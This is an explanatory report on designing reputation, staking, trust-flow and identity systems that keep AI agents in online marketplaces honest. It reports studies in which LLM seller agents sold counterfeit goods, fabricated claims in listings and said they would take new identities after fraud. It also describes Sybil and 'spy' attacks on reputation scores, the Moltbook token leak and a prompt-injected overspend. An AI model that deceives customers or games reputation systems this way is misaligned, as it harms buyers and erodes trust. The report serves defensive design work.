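Good ratings and a long record reinforce each other. In the paper's numerical examples, an agent's business is proportional to v, the square root of the product of its ratings (F) and its maturity (M). An agent with ratings of 0.9 therefore gets three times as much business with a maturity of 0.9 as with a maturity of 0.1.

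An honest agent earns f × v in a period, minus the cost of doing the work well and of having money tied up in the stake. A cheating agent gets

(θ − κS)v − κR.

An agent that cheats takes θ × v, loses its stake (a penalty known as *slashing*) and pays to start again. Under the model's assumption that θ is larger than f, a busy enough agent without a stake always gets more this period by cheating. The prospect of losing income while it rebuilds its reputation can still deter it.

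### Why a better name can be more tempting

A better reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also more to steal. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the agent values future income. In the model, a dollar earned one period from now is worth only a fraction β of a dollar today, where β is the *discount factor*. For each extra dollar of business per period, the agent can either steal θ dollars more, once, or stay honest and earn f dollars more every period, which is worth f/(1 − β) today. Gatta and colleagues find that, without a stake and when reputations change slowly, temptation grows with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − β).

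Suppose an agent charges a 10% fee and could steal half of the money it handles. With a discount factor of 0.95, each extra dollar of business adds 50 cents to what it could steal and $2 to the value of staying honest, so the agent becomes safer as its reputation improves. With a discount factor of 0.7, the extra dollar adds only 33 cents to the value of staying honest, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. The agent may still never cheat, because temptation can rise without becoming strong enough to act on.

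The result suggests that reputation works much better for some jobs than for others. A translator that keeps half of what customers pay it would lose a lot of income by cheating them. An agent that earns $20 a period for managing a $10,000 account has a fee share of 0.002. If it can take the whole account, and its discount factor is 0.95, each extra dollar under its management adds $1 to what it could steal but 4 cents to the value of staying honest, so even a long list of satisfied customers is weak protection for the next one.

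### A simplified example

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the costs of effort and staking. An agent handles 100 of business per period, earns a 10% fee and could take half. Starting again costs 10, and the discount factor is 0.95. Honest work brings in 10 per period, which is worth 10/0.05 = 200 in total.

If the agent cheats, it gets 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 now. Suppose it then goes T periods without income before its new name attracts as much business as the old one, and that it stays honest from then on. The value of cheating is

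40 + 200 × 0.95^(T+1).

With a stake share of 0.2, the agent loses another 20 when it cheats, so the immediate payoff falls from 40 to 20.

| Periods without income (T) | Value of cheating, no stake | Value of cheating, stake share of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230.0 | 210.0 |
| 1 | 220.5 | 200.5 |
| 2 | 211.5 | 191.5 |
| 3 | 202.9 | 182.9 |
| 4 | 194.8 | 174.8 |

Without a stake, an agent earns more by cheating than the 200 it would earn honestly if it can rebuild its name within three periods, but honesty earns more if rebuilding takes four or longer. With the stake, honesty earns more once rebuilding takes at least two periods. An agent that cheats again every time it has rebuilt its name can earn much more, up to 800 if rebuilding is instant, but the break-even point stays the same.

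Honest newcomers also have to wait, and they earn nothing while they do. Waiting four periods costs a newcomer about 37 of its 200, while waiting two costs about 20. The stake makes the shorter wait sufficient, which nearly halves the burden on newcomers. With a stake share above 0.3, cheating brings in less than one period's honest fee, so newcomers would not have to wait at all.

The example assumes that an agent that cheats has to start again from nothing, but the agent may do better to keep its old name. Suppose the latest period counts for 5% of the agent's ratings. A score of zero for that period would lower a rating of 0.9 to 0.855 and, by the square-root formula, reduce the agent's business by only about 2.5%. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is more attractive to an agent with a well-developed reputation if part of its record survives than if it has to start again. A marketplace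 that has proof of a theft should therefore remove the agent's whole record instead of adding one bad rating to it.

### What stakes cost honest agents

Money held as a stake cannot earn a return elsewhere, and honest agents bear that cost in every period. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake requirement gives honest agents less reason to do good work, because the extra business that good ratings bring becomes less profitable. They recommend a stake just large enough to prevent cheating and suggest paying interest on it.

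Large stakes also favour whoever has money. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a design for governing economies of agents, calculates that even a reduced stake for high-risk work would be $324,000, and that an agent would lose about $89 a day in returns on that money. It concludes that only agents with cheap capital could sensibly take such work. Small agents could pool their money, as the paper suggests, but one that cheated would then lose only part of the stake, so the others would need a way to keep it honest.

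### Who loses the money?

The model treats an agent and its operator as a single decision-maker. That fits when an operator tells an agent to steal, because the operator also gives up the future income from the agent's reputation. It fits less well when the agent cheats on its own initiative, because the operator may bear a loss that the agent never considered.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss on the company that provides the agent. The company makes specific promises, for example that its assistant will email only people on an approved list, and deposits money to back them. Software records each action the agent takes, and regular digital fingerprints of the record make later changes detectable. A user who notices a broken promise files a claim with a small deposit. The company then has three days to produce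 a record that matches the fingerprints, or it loses automatically. If an independent verifier finds a violation, the user receives a fixed payment. This gives the company a reason to build a better agent, whether or not the agent cares about money.

In tests on three collections of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. That rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded permissions and other relevant details more explicitly. The false-positive rate was about 7% in both versions, so honest companies would sometimes pay for violations that had not happened. The system can enforce only rules that a program can check against the record, which excludes rules such as "do not exaggerate."

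### Does the agent think ahead?

A reputation is worth protecting only if the agent can use it later. In the simplified example, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.8 raises the waiting time needed from four periods to seven. At 0.7, honest work is worth only 33 in total, so taking 40 now is better even if the agent never works again. An iLands agent about to run out of tokens is in a similar position, unless its owner tops up its balance.

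People also behave worse when they are about to leave. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, cite earlier research on eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left. They built a ten-round market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. When asked to imagine the current round was the last, every seller said it would sell low-quality goods. When told that fraud had ruined their reputations, 63.4% said they would take new identities. These answers are weak evidence of what agents would do, because the questions offered only two options and described the benefits of the dishonest one.

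The sellers behaved better than those answers suggest. Selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one earned $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale. Buyers bought everything on offer, so bad ratings never reduced a seller's sales. A seller interested only in profit would have lied every time, but only about 13% of sales were counterfeit. Since a good name had no value in this market, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the fear of losing one keeps sellers honest.

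The study does give some evidence that stakes reduce lying. In a second version, sellers could back a claim with $8, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge it. A seller caught lying lost $2 on the sale overall, so lying about a staked product was less profitable than honesty if buyers challenged more than a quarter of the lies. Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, which was about 3% of sales. This penalty works even in the last round, because the seller loses the money immediately. But when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices, the stake made little difference: there were 8.0 counterfeit sales with it and 9.8 without.

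Agents may also fail to connect a lost sale with the lie that caused it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had four models write product listings in a competitive market where complaints lowered a seller's reputation and sales. The penalty alone barely changed how much the models fabricated. Fabrication fell by around 60 percentage points for two open models, and by between 17 and 34 for two closed ones, when a short note after each fall in reputation prompted them to reconsider their recent changes and they remembered this lesson in later rounds. The note did not mention honesty. Explaining in every prompt that false claims would reduce sales worked less well, and about half of the added claims were still false. A marketplace therefore cannot assume that a penalty large enough to deter a calculating seller will deter an agent.

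### Names for sale

ERC-8004 lets owners sell an agent's name along with its ratings. This can encourage honesty, because an owner who plans to leave has a reason to protect the name's reputation until the sale. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which private sales of names have this effect.

A buyer may want the name only to cheat with it. In the simplified example, with a four-period wait, an honest newcomer would pay up to 47 for an established name, which saves it 37 in dues and 10 in set-up costs. A thief who plans to take 50 and disappear would pay up to 50, and so could outbid the newcomer. With a stake share of 0.2, the thief could offer no more than 30. Customers could also ignore ratings from before a sale, since a public ledger records the transfer of a name. But an owner can avoid that record by privately handing over the password or key that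 controls the account.

### Exaggeration that nobody exposes

Customers notice when their money disappears, but they may never find out that an agent exaggerated a product's merits. The cheating agent in Gatta and colleagues' work damages or abandons its reputation as soon as it cheats. Reputation can instead reward an agent whose exaggeration isn't exposed, because the agent keeps its name and its extra sales can bring in more ratings, which make its record look more mature.

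Even a small chance of exposure could change this. Suppose exaggeration earns the agent in the simplified example an extra 2 per period, and exposure would force it to start again and wait four periods. The agent would then lose about 45 if exposed, so a chance of exposure slightly more than 4% per period would be enough to make honesty more profitable.

A marketplace usually has to rely on complaints to expose a false claim, and some complaints are mistaken. Yang and colleagues' system therefore ignores complaints up to a threshold. This protected honest sellers completely in their simulation, whereas penalizing every complaint cost them 9% of their sales. But the threshold also lets a careful seller mislead some customers without a penalty. Suppose 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake and the marketplace ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%. If half of all misled customers complain,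 a seller can mislead about one customer in 18 without a penalty. If only a tenth complain, it can mislead half of its customers.

Yang and colleagues also assume that people check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints as a seller's reputation improves. Their system compensates by counting each complaint above the threshold up to 4.6 times as heavily against the most trusted sellers. That helps only if misled customers complain. A customer who was told that a battery "keeps your phone going all weekend" may assume, when the phone dies on Sunday, that they used it too much.

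## Scoring agents through people you already trust

A marketplace that acts on complaints and praise has to decide whose to count. On ERC-8004's cheaper networks, someone can post a rating from an invented customer for less than a cent, so a buyer may prefer to rely on ratings from people it already has some reason to trust.

Suppose a translation agent has 200 perfect ratings from unknown accounts and two poor ones from companies that Ana has dealt with for years. A *global* score averages all 202 ratings and is the same for everyone. A *personalised* score for Ana could count only the two poor ratings, but Bo, who knows neither company, would see no score.

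### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced an influential method that lies between the two. It was designed for file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers' computers and often got fakes. Everyone sees the same scores, but the calculation starts from a few *pre-trusted* members, such as the network's designers.

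Each member i subtracts its bad downloads from member j from its good ones, which gives a number s(i, j). It then turns these numbers into shares of trust:

c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / the sum of max(s(i, k), 0) over all members k.

The shares of trust that each member gives add up to 1, so a dishonest member cannot give an accomplice unlimited trust. A member with no good experiences gives all its trust to the pre-trusted members.

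The opinions of trusted members should count for more, but their own scores depend on other members' opinions. EigenTrust therefore repeats the calculation until the scores settle:

new t(j) = (1 − a) × the sum of c(i, j) × t(i) over all members i + a × p(j).

Here t(j) is member j's score and p(j) is its share of the initial trust, which is zero for ordinary members. In each round, members pass their scores to those they trust, except for a fixed fraction a, which returns to the pre-trusted members. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

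In the invented network below, a is 0.2 and A is the only pre-trusted member. In the last column, X has registered a second account, Y, and the two trust only each other.

| Member | Whom it trusts | Score when X is alone | Score when X has invented Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 47.2% | 38.0% |
| B | A (50%), C (30%), X (20%) | 37.7% | 30.4% |
| C | A | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| X | Nobody, then Y | 6.0% | 13.5% |
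| Y | X | – | 10.8% |

One invented friend, Y, more than doubles X's score and lifts it above C's, because the trust that reaches X now goes to Y and comes back. The fraction a that returns to A limits the damage. Even a thousand invented accounts would still share 24.3% of the trust, but if a were zero, X and Y alone would eventually hold all the trust in the network.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which 40% of members sent only fake files and vouched for one another. EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. The attackers did better when some of them acted as "spies", supplying only genuine files and vouching only for accomplices. By supplying 500 genuine files, the group got about 5,000 fakes accepted, twice as many as when each attacker mixed genuine files with fakes. An operator could copy this by having one agent do honest work and recommend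 a dishonest one.

A single score can also carry over between very different jobs. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts EigenTrust to AI agents and tracks reputation by topic, so that an agent's good reputation in one field is less useful for cheating in another.

### Why a score needs a starting point

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks. A score is *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of trust between members, not on who they are. A plain average is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if all members start with equal trust.

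An attacker can defeat a symmetric score by copying the whole network, inventing a twin for every member and duplicating every link between members. Because the copy has the same pattern of links as the original, a symmetric score gives each twin the same score as the member it imitates. The attacker then owns a twin that scores as high as the most trusted member, although no real member has ever trusted that twin.

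The result applies to a fixed network in which new names are free and the links are the only evidence. A marketplace can avoid it by charging for names or checking identities. Giving everyone the same score also avoids it, but such a score is useless for choosing between agents.

An asymmetric score starts from a particular member, such as the buyer. An attacker can copy that member but cannot make the calculation start from the copy. Asymmetry alone isn't enough, though. In the example, EigenTrust started from A, and X still gained by inventing Y. Cheng and Friedman give conditions that make scores safe when they follow paths of trust outwards from the buyer. Roughly, an attacker must not be able to raise a path's value by running it through extra identities or splitting it among several. X's loop with Y breaks this rule because X gets credit each time the same trust returns through the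 loop.

### Maximum flow

One safe method treats trust like water in pipes. Each link has a capacity, and an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the buyer.

Suppose a buyer trusts two companies with 50 units each. One of them extends 10 units of trust to a group of unfamiliar agents, and nobody else extends the group any. Even if the group is 1,000 invented agents that trust one another with a million units each, they can receive no more than 10 units in total from the buyer, because all of it has to pass through the 10-unit link. If the other company also extended 10 units, the limit would be 20. This solves the problem Douceur found with vouching, where a few accepted fakes could vouch for any number of others.

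The shared limit holds only if the flows happen at the same time. A marketplace that calculates each agent's score separately could give all 1,000 fakes a score of 10, and they could fill the first pages of its search results.

### Anduin

In November 2026 Ramji and colleagues, at the digital-currency company Circle, published the details of Anduin, which applies this idea to payment records. Their data cover x402 payments from 23 March to 26 August 2026, when 162,882 buyers made 66 million payments to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

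Anduin links each buyer to every provider that buyer has paid. To rate an unfamiliar provider for Ana, it looks for other buyers who have paid both that provider and one Ana already uses. An attacker can invent buyers and have them pay its own provider, losing no more than the transaction fees. But to affect Ana's rating, each invented buyer also has to pay a provider Ana already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back.

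Suppose Ana has paid a provider $4. One other buyer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to an unfamiliar one, and another has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways of scoring the unfamiliar provider:

- **Flow** uses ordinary maximum flow. Ana's $4 is the narrowest point, so the score is 4.
- **Sum** lets each of the other buyers use Ana's $4 separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- **Amplified flow** multiplies Ana's $4 by the number of connecting buyers and lets them share the resulting 8, so the score is 8.

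Ramji and colleagues proved that, with any of these methods, a fake provider's score cannot exceed what the attacker pays honest providers, however many buyers the attacker invents. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of Ana's existing providers and that no honest buyer has ever paid the fake one, so it does not cover a provider that does good work for a while and then cheats.

Ramji and colleagues used 90 days of payments up to 21 June to try to predict which new provider each buyer would choose next. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days. They tested the ratings on the 813 buyers whose first new provider had already served at least two buyers. These buyers had an average of about 381 candidate providers.

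They then added a fake provider, let a simulated attacker invent any number of buyers, and calculated the least the attacker would have to spend to get the provider to a given rank for all 813.

| Method | Buyers whose actual choice it ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers a provider has | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Spending by connected buyers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
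| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin: flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Anduin: sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Anduin: amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Collaborative filtering works like "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations. It counts how many connected buyers have paid the unfamiliar provider but ignores how much they paid, so an attacker can inflate the count with fake buyers who each make tiny payments.

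The $8,259 is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in total, and 23 times the $358 needed to manipulate collaborative filtering. These are Anduin's two headline figures, and neither compares the attacker's costs with what it could earn. Amplified flow also predicted choices slightly less well than collaborative filtering in this comparison, so its advantage is that it is harder to manipulate.

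A selective attacker would pay much less than 20%. Reaching first place for the largest buyer alone cost $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. Collaborative filtering did far worse, since the same attack cost only $1.86. If a place in the top ten is enough, the advantage over collaborative filtering falls from 23-fold to about 11-fold.

The attacker may also benefit from the real services that the honest providers it pays deliver. Anduin scores each provider separately, so once the attacker's invented buyers have made those payments, they can promote a second fake provider for little more than the transaction fees.

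### Limiting the money at risk

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve, published in October 2026, to limit how much honest buyers can lose, rather than to work out how good a seller is. An earlier theoretical proposal, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, also limited the damage each malicious user could do, without requiring honest users to share the same tastes.

In AgentValve, each link's capacity is an amount of money. A payment of $5 goes through only if paths from buyer to seller can carry $5, and a program on the blockchain then reserves that capacity so that no other payment can use it. A whole group of fake agents therefore shares one limit. If honest agents extend $20 in total to the group, they can have at most $20 at risk there at any moment, even if the group has thousands of members.

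Positive feedback from the buyer releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link of $5 from buyer to seller. Neutral feedback only releases the capacity. Negative feedback destroys it on every link along the path, so an agent that recommends cheats, as the spies in EigenTrust do, gradually loses the trust others have placed in it.

A malicious buyer can abuse this by complaining about honest sellers. Zhang and colleagues limit the length of paths. They prove that if no path has more than six links, the attacker can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it pays them.

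In tests with up to 10,000 invented identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. Under two rules based on global scores, it grew in proportion to the number of identities. This contrast was inevitable because Zhang and colleagues set up those two rules so that each new identity added the same risk. The tests do confirm that the program enforces its own limit.

Finding paths for honest payments was much harder. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from about six months of transfers between owners of ERC-8004 agents, assuming that every sender had been satisfied. They then tried 100 payments, each worth at most about $12, between owners connected by some path. The network could not carry 44 of them under any settings, and 50 went through under the most generous ones. These results overstate how useful the network would be today, because the average owner had a path to only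 about 19 of the other 1,054 owners (1.8%).

The network was also fragile. Removing its most important link cut off 12% of the connected pairs, and removing the top five cut off 30%. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, all payments went through under the generous settings, so AgentValve may work better if agents trade more widely. Cost is also a problem, because approving a payment over one direct link cost between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, while the median payment in Anduin's data was one cent.

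AgentValve limits the loss at any one moment, but losses can add up over time. If a buyer gives no feedback before the deadline, the program treats the silence as neutral and restores the capacity. A seller can therefore use the same $20 of trust to cheat customers again and again, as long as they don't realise it before the deadline.

### Newcomers and established sellers

A score based on existing relationships favours sellers who already have them. When Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest members who always downloaded from the most trusted source available, one member served nearly every request it could answer. The dominant member changed from run to run, so its position was largely luck. The imbalance mostly disappeared when members chose sources at random in proportion to their scores, and fake downloads did not increase.

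New members still had scores of zero, so Kamvar and colleagues reserved a 10% chance of selecting one of them. An attacker can take most of those selections by creating fake newcomers. If 990 of 1,000 unrated accounts are fake, the ten honest ones share 0.1% of the traffic. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each new member solve a captcha, but this is a weaker obstacle now that AI can often solve them.

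AgentValve instead lets a new seller pay a non-refundable fee to get an equal amount of trust from a *TrustRoot*, an agent that the system treats as honest. A seller that pays $20 can then take orders worth up to $20 at a time and earn more trust from satisfied buyers. A cheat that pays $20 and then steals $20 on a single order gains nothing. Like other entry fees, though, this favours newcomers with money.

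Anduin has no such entry route, and a new provider has no rating until a connected buyer pays it. A buyer also gets no ratings until it makes its first payment. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved providers, which gives whoever writes the list a lot of influence over which sellers become established. EigenTrust's pre-trusted members and AgentValve's TrustRoots have similar power, and both systems depend on their honesty.

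### What payments reveal

Anduin and AgentValve rely on public records that let anyone see which wallets do business together. Competitors who can identify a company's wallet could learn who its suppliers are. An attacker could also find the buyers who spend most and the providers they already use, which is the information it needs to target Anduin's ratings. One wallet can mix the purchases of several agents, so giving each agent its own would make the ratings more accurate, but it would also show outsiders what each agent buys.

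Anduin counts even a disappointed customer's payment in the provider's favour, and 51% of the buyer–provider pairs in its data had only one payment between them. Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the number of different days on which a buyer paid a provider. With this measure, amplified flow ranked the buyer's actual choice first 25.5% of the time, its best result over the 90-day window. They left the measure out of their main manipulation tests because they could not put a price on an attacker's waiting time. A customer who returns on another day gives better evidence of satisfaction than one who buys once, if the customer would have noticed being misled.

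## Tying an agent to someone who answers for it

Payment records can show that a wallet has returning customers, but they don't show who controls it. A buyer whose money has disappeared needs someone to complain to, and a marketplace that bans a cheat needs to know which other agents belong to the same person. *Credentials*, signed digital statements that a stranger can check, could supply this information. The party that signs a credential is its *issuer*.

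### Four claims about identity

A credential can make at least four claims about an agent, and each hinders different kinds of misconduct.

| Claim | Self-rating | Whitewashing | Impersonation | False advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is the same agent as before | No effect | No effect, since the agent can start again with a new credential | Stops others from using the agent's name | No effect |
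| This is an AI | No effect | No effect | Stops an agent from passing as a person, if it presents the credential | Corrects only the impression that a person is writing |
| This agent acts for a named party | Reveals it, if reviewers name their parties too | Makes a bad record follow the party | Stops agents from falsely claiming to represent the party | Gives customers somebody to complain to |
| A distinct human stands behind this agent | Limits how many ratings one person can post | Lets a marketplace keep out somebody it has banned | Stops one person from posing as many, but doesn't show who the person is | No effect |

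Kai Gritun's GitHub account supported the first claim, since only someone with its login could post from it. Kai Gritun made the second claim in an email to Lawson. Nobody publicly made the third claim, so a project had no operator to contact about a bad change.

An agent posing as human can leave out a credential stating that it is an AI. Such credentials therefore help most where people can prove that they are human, because an account with neither proof would then look suspicious.

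*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, which usually means one user's continuing session with it. The ID combines a unique code with information such as safety certificates, past incidents or the name of the company running the system. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads to that aircraft's history. If an agent creates 500 others to write to one person each, their IDs could all point back to the original.

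An instance is too narrow a unit for reputation, though. A seller who closes one session and opens another gets a new ID, and therefore a clean record, unless the ID also points to the user. Principal binding, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls *identity binding*, provides that link. It can work without making the user's name public, just as anyone can read a car's licence plate but needs access to a registry to find the driver.

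### One sale, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for agents to carry such credentials, based on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The design uses *tokens*, which here are short signed documents, not the units of text that language models process. Suppose Marta sells phone batteries and wants her agent to offer them on an online marketplace.

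1. Marta logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers her agent there. The provider issues one token that identifies Marta and another that describes the agent.
2. Marta signs a third token, which delegates authority to the agent. It allows the agent to list batteries and answer customers until Friday, and to spend up to $50 on advertising. It also contains digital fingerprints of the first two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different agent.
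3. The agent presents the tokens to the marketplace.
4. The marketplace checks the signatures, the fingerprints and the expiry date, and asks the provider whether the tokens are still valid. It then compares each request with Marta's limits. If a prompt injection persuades the agent to spend $60, the marketplace refuses.
5. The marketplace logs each action under both Marta's identifier and the agent's.
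6. If Marta cancels the delegation, the marketplace rejects the agent's next request.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, includes a sample token that shows how narrow an agent's permissions can be. The token lasts 24 hours and lets an email assistant read email, draft replies and view a calendar, but not send email. It identifies the user only as "user_456", so the service that receives it can recognise a returning customer without learning their name.

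Limits like these work because a program can enforce them. South and colleagues recommend specifying which files, accounts and services an agent can use, and consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous to rely on alone. A marketplace could easily cap Marta's agent at 20 messages a day, but it could not enforce honesty in the same way.

The tokens also don't show that Marta wanted any particular message sent. At a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov pointed out that an agent can present a valid login even though nobody has checked what its user intended. MJ Rathbun would have passed all the checks above, because its operator had told it to blog. Asking Marta to approve every message is not a good solution either. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*,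 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that people who get too many such requests start approving them by reflex.

### Stealing a reputation on Moltbook

Chan and colleagues list three ways to cheat a verifier: altering a genuine ID in transit, forging an ID in the issuer's name, and copying a genuine ID to another agent. Encrypted connections and signatures deal with the first two. Copying is harder to prevent, and it takes almost no effort if the credential is a *bearer token*, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it.

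Moltbook's agents logged in with bearer tokens. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to the forum's database in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Such keys are harmless if the database limits what they can do, but Moltbook had not set those limits. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone could read about 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages.

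One of the exposed records belonged to KingMolt, an account with 502,223 karma. A thief with its token could have used the account to recommend a cryptocurrency or a harmful tool, and readers would have seen the same name and karma as before. The thief would have skipped the long wait that newcomers face, and KingMolt's owner would have received the complaints. KingMolt may not have earned its score, because karma on Moltbook was easy to inflate, but a thief could have exploited a deserved reputation in the same way.

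Wiz reported no thefts, and Moltbook protected the login tokens within two hours of the first warning. Outsiders could still edit posts for about another hour, which Wiz's researchers confirmed by changing one. New tokens would shut out a thief from then on, but they could not show which earlier posts were genuine. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) also points out that operators can deny owning their agents. After a leak, an operator who planned a scam can plausibly blame a hijacker.

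Better credentials would have reduced the damage. An agent can sign each request with a secret key, while the website stores only a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. A thief who copied the website's database could not then log in as anyone. DPoP, a standard that @IT describes, ties login tokens to a key in this way. DPoP would not have stopped outsiders from editing posts directly in the database, and it doesn't help if a thief steals the secret key from the operator's computer.

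### A counterparty with invented friends

The Moltbook database listed only about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as evidence that agents' identities are easy to multiply. The report, written for the Australian government and published in August, sorts agents by who can set rules for them. One organisation may control all the agents, or several organisations may agree on common rules. In an open environment, nobody has authority over everyone.

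Their hypothetical example of a manufactured trusted counterparty is set in an open environment. An agent that wants a better reputation registers many identities, which vouch for one another and build up clean histories. A second agent, deciding whether to do business with the first, looks up its reputation and finds what seem to be many satisfied partners. The praise hides any real warning, and the second agent goes ahead with the deal. The self-funded reviewers on ERC-8004 may have been doing much the same.

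Reid and colleagues propose principal binding, which links each agent identity to a verified principal. A reputation system could then detect that all the praise comes from one party and disregard it. The owner of 88 agents could still run them all, but the system would no longer count them as 88 independent customers.

The remedy applies only to agents that have such credentials. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents, but agents that people run on their own computers have no comparable issuer, and nobody can force their operators to find one. A reputation system would therefore have to ignore or discount praise from unverified agents, including honest ones. Reid and colleagues contrast this with website security, where certificates became almost universal with help from Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that has no equivalent for agents.

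### One person without a name

A marketplace can also limit fake identities without knowing who anyone is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one, after a check that includes something offline, such as a passport or a visit in person.

The credential gives its holder a different pseudonym on each website. It also produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that the holder has a valid credential without revealing which one. The holder can't get a second pseudonym on the same website, so the website can refuse a second registration. Two websites cannot match their records, and the issuer doesn't learn where anyone has used the credential. This is a modern version of Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier.

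A person could use the same credential to vouch for agents. The marketplace would know that 30 agents had the same backer without knowing who the backer was. If one agent cheated customers and the backer did nothing, the marketplace could stop verifying any of that person's agents. A new name would not help the backer, because the credential would still be the same.

Adler and colleagues expect that even voluntary verification could work. Operators who behave well have a reason to verify their agents, so customers would start to suspect unverified ones. This reasoning assumes that honest operators can easily get a credential. Where they can't, customers would suspect honest newcomers too.

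Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers so that no single one can shut a person out, but this loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a marketplace accepts five issuers, one person can hold up to five accounts. A seller who needs 20 fake ratings then has to recruit at least three other people, which is still far harder than creating 20 wallets.

A cheated customer may need more than a pseudonym, because a personhood credential alone doesn't identify anyone to sue. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the real name and reveal it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The paper doesn't specify who could ask for the name or on what grounds.

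### What existed by late 2026

Companies had made the most progress with payments. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets customers of two banks authorise an agent to shop for them. The shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. These services identify a buyer's agent when it pays, so they don't help someone who receives a sales pitch from an unknown agent.

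Agents can also sign their web requests using a method called Web Bot Auth, which lets a website check which operator's key produced the signature. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations use such markers even though websites don't require them. A signature might have helped Tenner get past websites' bot defences, but only if those websites had chosen to admit signed agents.

NIST's work began with agents inside companies. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), left agents from untrusted outside sources for later, which excluded most of the agents that send unsolicited pitches. After receiving about 650 responses, NIST decided to cover consumer uses as well.

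In October NIST published ten principles, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it; its access should be temporary and revocable; and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

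One gap arises when agents hire other agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, explains that OAuth, the most common system for granting access, assumes that a person is present to consent and that only one program will use the access. But hours after Marta consents, her agent might hire a translation agent, which might then use a third service. No widely deployed token lets that service verify that the request traces back to Marta. Developers often get around this by letting an agent reuse its owner's login, which makes the agent's actions look like the owner's.

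### Objections

In South and colleagues' main design, the identity provider handles every login, so it could track a person's agents from one service to the next. They suggest using separate pseudonyms for each service, or credentials that a service can check without contacting the provider. Such credentials are harder to revoke, because a service that never contacts the provider may not find out that one has been withdrawn. Reid and colleagues note that the usual solution is to make credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

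Adler and colleagues concede that even an anonymous credential can discourage people from speaking freely if they don't trust it, though they add that websites can often recognise visitors through their browsers anyway. The risk of discouraging speech is a good reason not to demand credentials from everyone who posts on a forum. It is a weaker reason to allow anonymous selling, because someone who asks strangers for money has less claim to remain unaccountable than a whistleblower does. Chan and colleagues consider IDs most justified where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people, which covers most autonomous promotion.

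If customers dealt only with verified agents, people without official identification could not sell through an agent at all. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Chan and colleagues would let agents without IDs use services but limit how quickly they can act, so an unverified newcomer could still write to ten possible customers, but not to ten thousand.

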